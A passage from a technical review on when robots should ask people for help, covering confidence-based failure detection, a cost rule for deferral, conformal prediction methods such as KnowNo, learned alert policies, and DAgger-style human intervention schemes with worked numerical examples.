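### How common are confident errors?

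The INSIGHT results come closest to a direct count of confident errors. The best classifier missed 22% of the steps that needed help in the familiar kitchen and 57% in the altered one, where the objects had changed. Given how often help was needed, the robot would have wrongly gone ahead at about 6% of all steps in the familiar kitchen and 25% in the altered one. Some of these steps did no harm, since the annotator marked any action that failed to advance the task as needing help. But confident errors were about four times as common in the altered kitchen, where the robot also made more errors of every kind.

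A robot can be highly confident while performing a task badly, even when it succeeds. Valle and colleagues had three experts judge 908 successful runs by three VLA models. A run could count as a success even if the robot collided with objects or dropped them several times before finishing. π0's movements were often poor, although its uncertainty scores generally indicated high confidence.

When one signal indicates confidence in an action that is wrong, a second signal may still catch the error. How much the second signal helps depends on how the engineer combines the two. Suppose each of two independent alarms catches 80% of failures and wrongly goes off in 10% of successful runs. If the robot stops only when both go off, it catches 64% of failures, with false alarms in 1% of successful runs. If it stops when either goes off, it catches 96%, with false alarms in 19%. Real signals overlap,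 so the gain is smaller. For π0 on the Object tasks, Lyu and colleagues got ROC-AUCs of 88% and 92% from their two scores separately and 94% from a weighted sum.

Errors are hardest to catch when the state looks familiar and the robot's sampled actions hardly vary. If the dressing bottle is missing from an otherwise normal table, the features may stay close to those of successful runs, the sampled actions may be similar and the token probabilities may be high. A trained failure detector is more likely to catch such errors, but often only after the robot has made the mistake. Gu and colleagues show SAFE raising an alarm when an arm missed its grasp and went on to place an object it was not holding, and in another run after an object had slipped from the gripper. Alarms at these points can prevent further wasted movement, but they come too late to save a dropped glass.

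Some warnings come before the failure. Lou and colleagues trained LM-X on over 20,000 hours of robot recordings, including more than 1,000 hours of failed attempts. Its signals came an average of 1.54 seconds before a failure, compared with 0.93 seconds without the large-scale training. An arm can stop in that time, but a person who has to look up, understand the scene and answer will usually need longer.

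## How sure should a robot be before it acts without asking?

A failure detector can rank a robot's actions from safest to riskiest, but an engineer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the robot must stop and ask. Whether the robot should ask depends on how confident it is, how bad a failure would be, and how much trouble asking would cause.

### The cost rule

Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up a glass jug. Let p be the chance that it fails if it acts alone, and q the chance that it fails with a person's help. The value of q is above zero because people can give wrong answers and the arm can drop the jug while following a right one. Let C be the number of minutes of somebody's time that a failure takes up, and c the number that asking takes up.

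Acting alone has an expected cost of pC, and asking has an expected cost of c + qC. The robot should therefore ask when pC > c + qC, which is the same as

p > q + c/C.

With q = 0.01 and c = 2 minutes, if breaking a jug wastes 100 minutes, the robot should ask whenever its chance of failure is above 0.01 + 2/100, or 3%. If dropping an empty plastic cup wastes 5 minutes, the threshold is 0.01 + 2/5, or 41%. A robot that is 90% sure of its grasp should therefore ask before picking up the jug but pick up the cup without asking.

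No single confidence level suits both objects. With a 90% cut-off, the arm would pick up the jug at an 8% risk of failure, losing an expected 8 minutes when asking would have taken 3. It would also ask about the cup at a 15% risk, taking about 2 minutes when acting would have lost an expected 0.75.

If asking is worse than failing, c/C is above 1 and the robot should never ask. Less reliable help also raises the threshold. If the person's help leaves a 10% chance of failure instead of 1%, the threshold for the jug rises from 3% to 12%.

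A robot never knows p exactly, but small errors near the threshold do little harm. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) analyses a similar choice, in which one model can pass an input to another, and shows that the penalty for a wrong decision grows with the difference between the two models' chances of error. In the jug example, a robot that acts alone at a 4% risk loses, on average, only one minute compared with asking, but one that acts alone because it mistakes a 50% risk for 2% loses 47.

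### The reject option

The rule predates robots that learn. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to answer. Researchers now call this choice a *reject option*. In the rule's simplest form, the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer and c for declining. The system should answer only if the probability of its best answer is above 1 − c. This is the robot's rule with C = 1 and q = 0, so it assumes that nothing goes wrong in the rejected cases.

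If c is 0.2, the system needs to be more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that a true figure of 88% or 96% makes no difference, since the system answers in both cases. A robot's confidence therefore only needs to be on the right side of the threshold, not accurate everywhere. But the threshold depends on how bad a failure would be, so a robot that handles both jugs and plastic cups needs accurate confidence at several levels.

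Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give a version of the rule that accounts for the helper's mistakes. A model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of calling the expert. If every failure has a loss of C, this becomes pC − qC ≥ c, which is the same as the robot's rule. They point out that deferring is useful only to the extent that the expert does better than the model. If nobody can read the label on a bottle, asking will not resolve the robot's uncertainty.

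*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejection for ambiguity from rejection for novelty. Confidence-Based Autonomy tests for the two separately. Chow's rule suits ambiguity better because it takes the probabilities as given, and in a novel state they may be wrong.

### When the robot should simply try

Failures usually do little harm when the robot can undo them. Suppose an arm misses an empty plastic cup half the time, and each miss wastes ten seconds. If the attempts are independent, it will miss once on average before it succeeds, for an average delay of ten seconds. A two-minute question would take twelve times as long. If the robot asked before every such grasp, its owner would probably stop using it.

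The attempts may not be independent, though. The arm that reached for a missing dressing bottle would have failed however many times it tried. Each miss is evidence that p is higher than the robot assumed, so the robot should try a few times and then ask. The harm from a failure also depends on the state. A missed grasp is harmless if the cup is empty, but could ruin a laptop if the cup is full of coffee.

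Irreversible errors call for a different approach. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that most learning theory assumes a learner can make up for any mistake later, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They describe a problem with two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The learner cannot tell from its experience which is which, and trying one to find out may leave it with low reward forever.

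Asking a person who knows the answer can solve this problem, but the learner may have to ask very often. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that in general a learner either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the helper's way of acting belongs to a class of rules that could be learned if mistakes were harmless. The 2025 work proves that in such cases a learner can come close to the helper's performance while asking less and less often, provided that what it learns in one state carries over to similar states.

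That proof supports asking in unfamiliar states, but its bound on the average reward lost per step shrinks very slowly. If n numbers describe the state, the bound on total lost reward over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the bound on the average shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). With four numbers, as in Chernova and Veloso's driving simulator, cutting the bound on the average to a tenth would take ten billion times as many steps. This is a worst case, and real tasks may be much easier, but the theorem gives no practical limit on how often a household robot would have to ask.

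### Conformal prediction, step by step

The cost rule requires a reliable p, but raw confidence scores are often badly calibrated. *Conformal prediction* avoids this problem by using past cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate at or below a stated maximum, provided new cases resemble the past ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard procedure, which works with any model's scores.

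Suppose someone tells a robot to "put the cup in the bin" when there are several cups on the table. The robot gives each cup a confidence score, and the scores add up to 1. The engineer accepts a 10% error rate, meaning the right cup may be missing from the robot's shortlist in one new case out of ten.

1. The engineer collects 19 calibration cases that the robot did not train on, and records which cup the person meant in each.
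2. For each case, the engineer computes a score: 1 minus the robot's confidence in the right cup. A high score means that the robot gave the right cup little weight.
3. The engineer sorts the scores. Suppose they are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.28, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44, 0.51, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.83.
4. With n cases and an error budget of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.66.
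5. In a new case, the robot shortlists every cup with a score of at most 0.66, which means a confidence of at least 0.34. If exactly one cup is on the shortlist, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks.

In one new case, the robot's confidence is 0.81 for the blue cup, 0.14 for the white one and 0.05 for the glass. Only the blue cup reaches the threshold of 0.34, so the robot puts it in the bin. In another case, the confidences are 0.52, 0.41 and 0.07. The blue and white cups both reach the threshold, so the robot asks which of the two the person means.

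The threshold works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, the score of its correct cup is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all the scores are sorted. It exceeds the 18th smallest old score only if it takes one of the top two positions, and the chance of that is 2/20, or 10%. The guarantee holds even if the robot's confidences are inaccurate, but if they are close to random, the shortlists become long and the robot asks almost every time.

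A stricter budget requires more cases, at least nine for a budget of 10% and at least 99 for 1%. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so every option stays on the shortlist.

The 10% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With only 19 cases, the engineer has about an 8% chance of drawing a set whose threshold leaves out the right cup in more than a fifth of new cases. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 cases, at which point typically between 88% and 92% of shortlists include the right answer.

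### KnowNo and its successors

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to robots that plan with a large language model. In its system, KnowNo, the model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model's probability for each letter is its confidence in that option, and a conformal threshold determines which options make the shortlist.

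Allowing a 10% error rate at each step would be too lenient for a task with many steps. If the errors were independent, the right option would be on the shortlist at every step of a ten-step task only 35% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks, using the lowest confidence that the model gave to the right option at any step as the confidence for the task.

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo in simulation, with instructions that were vague about an object ("receptacle" for a bowl), a number ("a few blocks") or a position ("next to the green bowl"). They set a target success rate of 85% and ran 200 trials for each kind of vagueness. Overall, KnowNo came closer to the target than five other methods did.

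The researchers then used two real robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, about which the model had only partial information. A mobile robot in an office kitchen carried out requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was both a plastic bowl and a metal one. "Simple Set" in the table shortlists options, starting with the most confident, until their combined confidence reaches a chosen level. The researchers adjusted that level to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation. All figures are percentages of trials.

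| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (75) | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| | Simple Set | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| | No help | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Office kitchen (85) | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| | Simple Set | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| | No help | 62 | 51 | 0 |

KnowNo met both targets for choosing the right plan, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The arm's failures accounted for most of the gap. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, that the text describes the scene correctly and that the person answers faithfully.

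The robots also asked for help often. In the kitchen, the robot asked in 67 of every 100 trials and completed 25 more tasks as a result, so most requests did not change the outcome. Asking this often is worthwhile if a failed task is more than 2.7 times as bad as a question. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, a weaker model that was often biased towards options D and E regardless of their content, planning success stayed at 87% but the request rate rose to 86%.

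Later work reduced the number of questions and extended the method to new settings. *Introspective Planning* (2024) improves how the language model reasons about ambiguity before it chooses. At the same target success rates, it asked fewer unnecessary questions than KnowNo and shortlisted fewer unsafe options. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives each robot in a team its own shortlist, so a supervisor can tell which robot needs help. *CPNav* (2026) applies the method to a robot that searches unfamiliar buildings for an object. It calibrates on whole routes and uses the threshold to discard doubtful actions.

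Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, adapted the approach to simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, where routes vary in length and the available moves change at every step. They found that calibrating on individual steps can stop the robot from ever asking. With two of their scoring methods, the policy's most probable move always scores zero. If that move is right in most calibration steps, the threshold is also zero, and every shortlist contains only that move. Their method instead calibrates on the worst score from each route. It also multiplies the threshold by 2 minus the policy's highest probability, which lets more moves onto the shortlist when the policy is less certain. The multiplier is 1.05 when the most probable move has a probability of 95%, and 1.6 when it has a probability of 40%.

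### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee in the cup example is that the right cup will be on the shortlist in at least 90% of new cases, on average, if the new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. It does not limit the risk in any particular case. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. A method that is always right about the first group and always wrong about the second satisfies a 90% guarantee. Likewise, a robot could handle every plastic cup correctly and choose wrongly whenever the right object was glass, and it would still meet the guarantee if glass made up a tenth of its cases.

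The guarantee allows the right option to be missing from 10% of all shortlists, including those for which the robot asks for help, so more than 10% of its unassisted actions can be wrong. Suppose a robot asks in 67 cases out of 100 and the right option is missing from ten shortlists. If all ten are among the 33 cases in which it acts alone, it is wrong in about 30% of those cases.

This does not fit the cost rule well, because that rule requires the chance that the specific action will fail and sets a different limit for each object. An engineer can choose a smaller budget for a robot that handles expensive things, but within that budget the basic method counts a broken jug and a dropped plastic cup as equal errors.

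### Why it lapses in unfamiliar states

The argument about ranks fails if the new case comes from a different source. Suppose the engineer calibrates the robot in one kitchen and moves it to another, where the cups look different and the robot's confidence in the right cup falls below 0.34 in 40% of cases. The shortlist then omits the right cup in those cases, although the engineer set a budget of 10%. More calibration cases from the first kitchen would not change this. The robot might also act without asking in those cases, because if it is 90% confident in the wrong cup, that cup is the only one on the shortlist.

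Feliren and colleagues randomly divided routes from the same pool into calibration and test sets 300 times. The share of routes with the right move on every shortlist was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they calibrated in some buildings and tested in others, that share fell below the target. The average over individual steps still met its targets, but a robot can get lost after one bad step. For manipulation, Karli and colleagues note that the guarantee of their conformal thresholds formally holds when the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution. Their runs with moved or unseen objects did not meet this condition.

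A robot needs help most in unfamiliar states, where its actions are more likely to fail, but its calibration cases don't represent those states. The cost rule doesn't solve this problem, because it needs an estimate of p that past cases cannot supply.

### Proposed repairs

The standard fix is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this method, which weights each case by how much more common such cases are in the new setting than in the old one. It assumes that only the mix of situations has changed, not the right action in each one.

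Suppose 2 of the 19 cup cases were in dim light, but half the cases in the new kitchen are. Each dim case gets a weight of 4.75 and each bright one a weight of 0.56. Because the two dim cases count for as much as the other seventeen, the set is only as informative as about seven equally weighted cases. The method also gives the new case its own weight and assumes the worst about its unknown score. For a new dim case, that weight is 20% of the total, which is twice the error budget. No threshold is high enough, so the robot has to ask in every dim case, which is safe but no better than a rule to ask whenever the light is dim.

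If none of the calibration cases took place in dim light, there are no similar cases to give more weight to. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) explain in *KMM-CP* that the weights then become extreme and the threshold unstable. Their method identifies new cases with no similar calibration cases and leaves them out, so the guarantee applies only to the rest. In tests on predicting molecular properties, it more than halved the gap between promised and actual coverage. A robot could ask for help in the excluded cases, which is close to the purpose of the distance test in Confidence-Based Autonomy.

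A robot may need much more calibration data even when some of its existing cases are similar to the new ones. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare kind of case becomes 21 times more common. Under a bound that scales with this ratio, the calibration set is in effect 21 times smaller. The 400 calibration cases in KnowNo's experiments would then count as about 19.

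Another fix sets a separate threshold for each kind of situation, so that errors cannot concentrate in one of them. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) does this for a vehicle's predictions of its own movement. The software groups situations by speed, command and camera view, so that what it learns on one icy road can apply to another that looks similar. In simulation, the method worked in new environments without any calibration data from them. But the vehicle must have driven on some ice before, and each group needs enough cases.

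Engineers can also let the threshold change while the robot works. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) extends the method to conditions that drift over time, for example by giving recent cases more weight. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adjusts the threshold whenever the teacher gives feedback, even if feedback is infrequent, and asks for more when the teacher's behaviour has changed. This suits tasks where a few errors are acceptable. Marques and Berenson note that guarantees of this kind hold only in the long run, so they do not cover the first jug the robot handles in a new kitchen.

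All these repairs extend the guarantee to situations that the calibration cases represent poorly, but not to situations they don't represent at all. For those, the engineer has to rely on a novelty signal and have the robot ask for help when the signal is high.

### Learning when help is useful

Conformal methods limit errors but don't account for the value of the help. A robot can instead learn from experience which requests are worthwhile. *PACT* (2026) trains a household assistant to decide whether to ask. The assistant earns 1 for correctly going ahead without asking, and 1 minus a penalty for asking a necessary question. It loses 1 for failing to ask when it should have, and loses the same asking penalty for an unnecessary question.

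Let r be the chance that a question is necessary and c its cost. Under these rewards, asking earns r − c on average and going ahead earns 1 − 2r, so the assistant should ask when r > (1 + c)/3. With a cost of 0.2, that threshold is 40%. Even with no cost, the assistant would not ask below 33%, because it earns a point for correctly going ahead and nothing for an unnecessary question. Under the cost rule, a question with no cost is worth asking whenever help lowers the chance of failure. The designer's choice of rewards therefore makes the assistant more reluctant to ask, an effect that is easy to overlook.

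Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, studied a robot that explores tunnels and other difficult terrain while a remote operator supervises it. The operator can help by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Many such robots raise an alert by a fixed rule, for example when they have moved too slowly for too long. Jiang and colleagues object that such a rule ignores how difficult the surroundings are, whether the robot could recover by itself and how much the operator's earlier interventions helped. In the cost rule's terms, both p and q vary from moment to moment, and q also varies between operators.

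Their policy receives a recent history of the robot's speed, position changes and explored area, along with local maps of obstacles. It learned from 134 simulated missions. Its network was also trained to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help. During training, the policy gained a point for each step in which the robot explored new ground and lost one for each step in which it did not. An alert that led to a successful intervention earned between 6 and 11 points. If the operator ignored an alert, the policy lost a point if the robot made progress anyway and gained one if it stayed stuck.

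A successful alert earned these points even if the robot would have recovered alone, so the policy might have learned to ask for help the robot didn't need. Jiang and colleagues checked whether the interventions made a difference by replaying 40 simulated situations with and without them. On average, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

In simulation with novice operators, the learned policy explored 217 square metres, compared with 190 for a fixed rule based on movement and progress. A simpler rule that used the network's two forecasts directly explored 205. Under that rule, the robot asked for help when its expected progress without help was below 0.2 and expected helpfulness was above 0.2, both on scales from 0 to 1. The forecasts also improved the learned policy, which explored only 199 square metres when trained without them. Every method explored more with expert operators,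 and the full policy again explored the most.

Twenty people then each supervised a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, in three ten-minute sessions, while also checking the objects it had detected. The table gives averages per session.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
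| Recovery time after an alert (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The robot explored 14% more ground and raised 37% fewer alerts with the learned policy than with the fixed rule. The difference in recovery time could be due to chance. Operators found the work less demanding with the learned policy, but they did not trust the robot more or rate its alerts as more useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a fixed rule is easier to understand because its alerts come when the robot has visibly stopped.

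The fixed rule in this study responded to movement and progress, not to confidence, so the result does not show that a learned policy is better than a conformal threshold. Most participants were novices, and the study covered only one kind of task. Exploration also suits this kind of learning, because the robot gets feedback at every step and a wrong decision usually wastes only a little time. An arm that breaks a jug once in a thousand attempts would give the policy very few examples of the failures that matter most, and the learned policy has no guaranteed error rate to make up for that shortage.

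## What kind of help should a robot ask for, and what does it learn from the answer?

The operator who placed waypoints for the exploring robot could give only one kind of help. The cost rule was similarly simplified, because it used one cost for asking and one chance of failure afterwards. In practice, both numbers depend on what the robot asks for. For example, a person needs only a few seconds to tell a robot arm which bin to use, but can't tell it how to hold a slippery glass.

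### Four kinds of request

| Request | What it settles | What the person has to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | What the person wants | Say a few words | How to do it |
| Single correct action | The next step in this state | Enter one command | The steps after that |
| Takeover | This run, or a difficult part of it | Control the robot directly | Often, why the person moved as they did |
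| New training data | A skill the robot lacks | Demonstrate the task repeatedly | The current run, until training ends |

Suppose somebody says "put the cup in the bin", and a failure wastes 5 minutes. In one kitchen there are two bins, the robot has no idea which one the person means, and its grasp fails 20% of the time. It therefore succeeds in 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of cases. In another kitchen there is only one bin, but the cup is slippery and the robot also succeeds 40% of the time. A question takes 0.2 minutes and a takeover takes 2, and a person at the controls fails 2% of the time. The expected costs in minutes are:

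| | Two bins | Slippery cup |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ask which bin | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Request a takeover | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The robot's confidence is 40% in both kitchens, so it can't choose which request to make from confidence alone. With the slippery cup, asking a question is worse than not asking, because the answer doesn't improve the grasp. With two bins, a takeover works but is almost twice as burdensome as a question. The resulting recording of a cup going into the left bin also doesn't show whether the person wants that bin always or only for dirty cups.

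If the robot handles slippery cups every day and each one requires a two-minute takeover, half an hour of demonstrations that solved the problem would save time after fifteen cups.

### Who decides when a person steps in

In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the teacher provides single correct actions. Ross and colleagues first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the teacher supplies the right action for every state it visits. The algorithm adds these state-action pairs to all the earlier data before training the next policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the teacher's job as deciding whether the learner's action was right and, if not, what it should have been.

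With enough rounds of training, the best of these policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on, and ε is the lowest error rate that any single policy could have achieved on the states visited during training. For a 100-step task with u = 5 and an error rate of one in a thousand, the main term of the bound is 0.5, compared with 10 for behavioural cloning.

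The guarantee assumes that the teacher's answers stay reliable. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people's answers get worse under this arrangement. A driver steers partly by feeling how the car responds. If the learner has full control, turning the wheel has no effect, so the driver loses that feedback. In another version of DAgger, a weighted coin toss decides at each step whether the car follows the driver's command or the learner's. The wheel then seems to lag, the driver may overcorrect, and the overcorrections become training data.

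HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the person decide when to step in. The robot acts until the person notices danger, takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the person's part of the run becomes training data. Kelly and colleagues used a real car and simulated obstacles to test policies trained with HG-DAgger, DAgger and behavioural cloning. Over 5,000 recorded steps, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the behavioural cloning policy collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little data for firm conclusions.

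A person watching the robot can catch errors it makes while confident, but someone has to watch all the time. Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where people cannot recognise and react to danger quickly.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses software to decide when the learner may act. The networks in the learner's ensemble must roughly agree, and their average action must be close to the teacher's. The second condition is demanding because the teacher has to supply an action at every time step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes. The method also assumes that unfamiliar states are risky and that the teacher has one main way of acting. If teachers sometimes pass a post on the left and sometimes on the right, every network may average the two routes and agree on steering into the post. Comparing that action with the teacher's would catch the error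 during training, but this check is no longer available once the teacher has left.

Disagreement can also be low in a familiar state where a small error ruins the task, such as when a spoon is close to somebody's mouth. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a second signal, risk. A network estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal from the current state, and risk is 1 minus that estimate. The robot asks a person to take over if either disagreement or risk is too high. It takes control back when its action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, which prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth.

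With ThriftyDAgger, the user sets a budget for help requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets the novelty and risk thresholds to match. In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behavioural cloning. Removing either the novelty signal or the risk signal reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49.

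| Method | Who decides | What the person does | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Nobody; every visited state gets a label | Supplies an action for each state | Mistakes in the labels, and harm done while the learner is in control |
| HG-DAgger | The person | Watches constantly, sometimes takes over | Anything the person notices too late |
| EnsembleDAgger | The software | Supplies an action at every step | After training, errors on which the networks agree |
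| ThriftyDAgger | The software | Takes over on request | Errors that both signals miss or that exceed the budget |

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers in a run, L is the time lost in switching control and I is the number of actions the person takes per takeover. While training on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human actions per successful run, and HG-DAgger needed 1.49 takeovers and 20.3 actions. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch takes more than about 38 time steps.

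The formula leaves out time spent watching, which is the main burden of HG-DAgger. Ten people later each supervised three simulated robots at once. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, even though the person was also playing a memory card game, and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, when the person only watched and helped.

### Choosing between a question and a takeover

None of these methods can ask what the person wants. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, describe a system that chooses between acting, asking a question and requesting a takeover. They call it *uncertainty-aware policy steering*. "Steering" here means choosing among actions that an existing policy proposes. It works as follows:

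1. The policy proposes ten ways to carry out the next stage of the task, such as grasping or placing.
2. A *world model*, a network trained to predict what the cameras would show after an action, predicts the outcome of each proposal. A single action chunk is too short to judge, so the policy plans its next chunk from the predicted image, and this repeats until the stage is complete.
3. A vision-language model describes each outcome in words, for example "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The software merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds the option "none of the above".
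4. A vision-language model acts as a verifier and gives each option a probability of matching the instruction. A threshold set by conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a shortlist.
5. If the shortlist contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, adds the answer to the instruction and checks again. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot requests a takeover.

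The verifier tended to be overconfident when it judged the options directly, so Yuan and colleagues have it first list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the options under each one. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the person's "dominant-hand side", and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. If the verifier gives an 80% chance that the person is right-handed, the right-hand hole gets 80% and "none of the above" gets 20%. With a threshold of 15%, both are on the shortlist, so the robot asks. The answer determines whether it also needs a takeover. If the person is left-handed, only "none of the above" remains, and the robot requests one.

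Yuan and colleagues tested the system on a robot arm with two tasks: putting a cup into a bin marked "clean" or "dirty", and inserting a table leg into one of two holes. Half of the 40 instructions were clear and half were ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin". The table gives percentages for the 20 ambiguous cup trials. Forewarn is an earlier system that uses a verifier but does not calibrate it or ask questions.

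| | Succeeded | Acted and failed | Requested needed help | Requested unneeded help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarn | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| New system | 65 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| New system after retraining | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Human effort here means the share of a run's time steps in which a person intervened. In this comparison, EnsembleDAgger requested a takeover whenever its networks disagreed strongly.

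| Task | New system | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup placing | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block insertion | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Each question counted as one step of human effort, which favours the new system. If a run has 100 steps, half the runs include a question, and reading and answering it takes as long as five steps, the rates would rise by 0.02, to 0.08 for the cup and 0.07 for the block. The new system would still be ahead of HG-DAgger on the cup task but behind it on the block task. But HG-DAgger's figures leave out the time the person spent watching. The new system would remain ahead of EnsembleDAgger after either adjustment.

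The target was for the shortlist to be right in at least 85% of cases, but that guarantee assumes the descriptions match what the actions would really do. If the world model predicts that a block will slide into its hole when it would jam against the rim, the verifier may approve the action and the robot will make a confident error. This seems to be a problem in practice too. After retraining, the cup task reached an overall success rate of 85%, but block insertion and the simulated task fell somewhat short, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting precise contact.

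### Asking a question that a person can answer

A question helps only if it concerns the part of the instruction that is unclear. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three problems in its title, which researchers often confuse. If there are several apples, "pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous, and the robot should ask which one. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague, because it sets no standard for "thoroughly". The robot could ask whether wiping the surface is enough, but asking "which table?" would be useless. In a room with several tables, "move closer to the table" is both ambiguous and vague, so the answer "the round one" would still leave open how close to go.

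Sometimes the robot should look for itself instead of asking. If somebody tells it to pick up a toy car from under the table and it cannot see the car, Sun and colleagues recommend that it move to get a better view. The person may not know exactly where the car is either, and the robot can look without taking up their time.

When the problem is ambiguity, the question should offer every option that fits. KnowNo's calibration is designed to include at least one acceptable option on the shortlist, which can leave the robot with a single option and no reason to ask. Yuan and colleagues aim to include all the acceptable options, so the robot asks about both the clean bin and the dirty bin. This tends to make shortlists longer and questions more frequent. The person also needs a way to reject every option, or they will have to give a wrong instruction when none of the options is right.

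A person asked to take over from a robot needs to know when to act and what the problem is. Assistron, an assistive robot arm described below, signals a change of control on a screen and through vibration in the joystick. These signals show when to act but not what the problem is. That may be enough for Assistron, because it always asks at the same point in a task, when the gripper is about to open or close.

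The evidence for this advice is thin. Sun and colleagues proposed a conceptual scheme but did not test it with users, and Yuan and colleagues evaluated their whole system without comparing different wordings. Neither paper shows whether people respond faster or more accurately to a list of options than to an open question.

### What a takeover teaches

When an operator takes over, the robot can record better movements, but the reason for them may be unclear. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug towards a coffee machine when an operator takes over, lifts the mug and sets it on the tray. The operator may have wanted to avoid hitting the machine, to keep the mug upright or to place it more precisely. If the policy is simply trained on the new actions, it may learn to lift the mug by the same amount in the same place.

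In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) ask the operator to add a one-sentence explanation to the correction, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns the sentence and the recording into a short program with two main parts. A *gate* determines when the correction applies, for example only while the robot is placing the mug. A *cost* measures how badly a movement violates it, for example by how far the mug tilts. The software then checks the program against the recordings. If the cost isn't higher just before the takeover than during it, the model revises the program. When the same problem is about to recur, the VLA model proposes several action chunks, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost.

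On a simulated task of placing a mug in a coffee machine, this method succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, while ordinary fine-tuning on takeovers, in the style of HG-DAgger, reached 28%. Bahety and colleagues are inconsistent about whether fine-tuning had the same number of corrections or three times as many, but the difference is large either way. Across three simulated tasks, fine-tuning helped when the robot started from the states where the corrections took place, but not when the objects had moved. On three real tasks, the new method completed 61.0% of the stages on average, against 35.1% for the next-best method.

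The explanation has to describe something visible in the positions of objects, so the method cannot directly represent "grip it more gently" or "this cup is full".

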